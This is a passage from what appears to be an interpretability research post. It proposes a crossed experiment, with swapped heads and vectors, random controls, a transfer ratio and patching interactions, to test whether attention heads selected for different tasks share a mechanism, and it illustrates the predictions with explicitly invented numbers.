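Here a is trained and o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at a random head can use information about truthfulness from the other heads. LoFiT's offsets have a fixed strength and can't do this, and on TruthfulQA its selected heads still outperformed random ones. Together, the two results suggest that the choice of heads matters less as the intervention becomes more flexible.

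A successful head swap shows that researchers can control a behaviour using heads selected for another task, which is useful in practice. But the model may not normally use those heads for that behaviour, so the result has limited implications for overlap.

### A crossed test

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by testing heads and vectors in different combinations. They would first select an equal number of heads for each of two tasks, A and B. They would then draw random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, leaving out any head selected for either task.

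The researchers would then compute A's vector and B's vector at every head in all these sets. They would need to use different examples for selecting heads, computing vectors and testing, so that noise in one step can't favour the same heads in the next. They should also scale the vectors so that each changes the residual stream by the same amount. Otherwise a set could do better just because its heads have larger outputs.

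If the two lists share many heads, swapping whole lists changes very little. In that case, researchers should swap only the heads unique to each task and test the shared heads as a separate group, as Li and Subramani did with their circuits.

The table shows what five hypotheses predict for task A. All the numbers are invented. They are effects in arbitrary units, where 10 is the effect of A's own vectors at A's own heads:

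| Hypothesis (invented numbers) | A's heads, A's vectors | B's heads, A's vectors | A's heads, B's vectors | B's heads, B's vectors | Random heads, A's vectors | A's heads, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared heads, different content | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate heads | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Location hardly matters | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
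| General disruption | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

If tasks A and B share a mechanism, B's vectors should also work on task A. If they share only the heads, A's vectors should work at B's heads, but B's vectors should have no effect on task A. Without the random heads, we couldn't tell whether A's vectors work at B's heads because the tasks use the same heads for different content or because location hardly matters.

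The last column is for behaviours that a model might lose simply because its processing was disrupted. If random vectors work as well as A's, the effect doesn't depend on what the vectors contain. Testing a third, unrelated task would help confirm this, since general disruption should affect that task too.

None of these predictions depends on how many heads the two lists share. The results in the first row could occur with no shared heads, which would suggest that different heads contribute to the same mechanism, and those in the second row could occur even when the lists share most of their heads.

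Real results will fall between the rows, so it helps to express how well B's heads serve task A as a fraction. If g(H, v) is the effect of using vectors v at heads H, and R is the random set, then

transfer = [g(B's heads, A's vectors) − g(R, A's vectors)] / [g(A's heads, A's vectors) − g(R, A's vectors)]

A value of 1 means B's heads are as good as A's, and 0 means they are no better than random heads. For the invented numbers in the first row, the fraction is (9 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.88. It becomes meaningless when A's own heads barely beat random ones, as happened on some of LoFiT's tasks.

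The researchers should run the test with both computed and trained vectors. If A's heads are better only with computed vectors, this is probably because A's vectors are less noisy there. LoFiT's swaps cover part of the trained version, but Yin and colleagues did not apply one task's trained vectors to another, so their results can't distinguish between the first two rows.

Because steering shows only what the heads can be made to do, a second part of the experiment would have to test what the model uses them for. The researchers would replace the heads' outputs with their values on corrupted prompts and measure the damage D to each task. To look for backup heads, they would replace A's and B's heads separately and then together:

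interaction = D(both sets) − D(A's heads) − D(B's heads)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replacing either set alone lowers accuracy on task A by three points and replacing both lowers it by 25. The interaction is 19 points (25 − 3 − 3), which suggests that each set can partly make up for the loss of the other. Repeating the calculation with pairs of random sets would show how much of this comes from replacing twice as many heads.

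The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. With n random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when none of them does as well as the selected heads. Reaching 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 sets, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99. Testing that many sets takes little compute with computed vectors, but with trained vectors every random set needs its own training run for each task.
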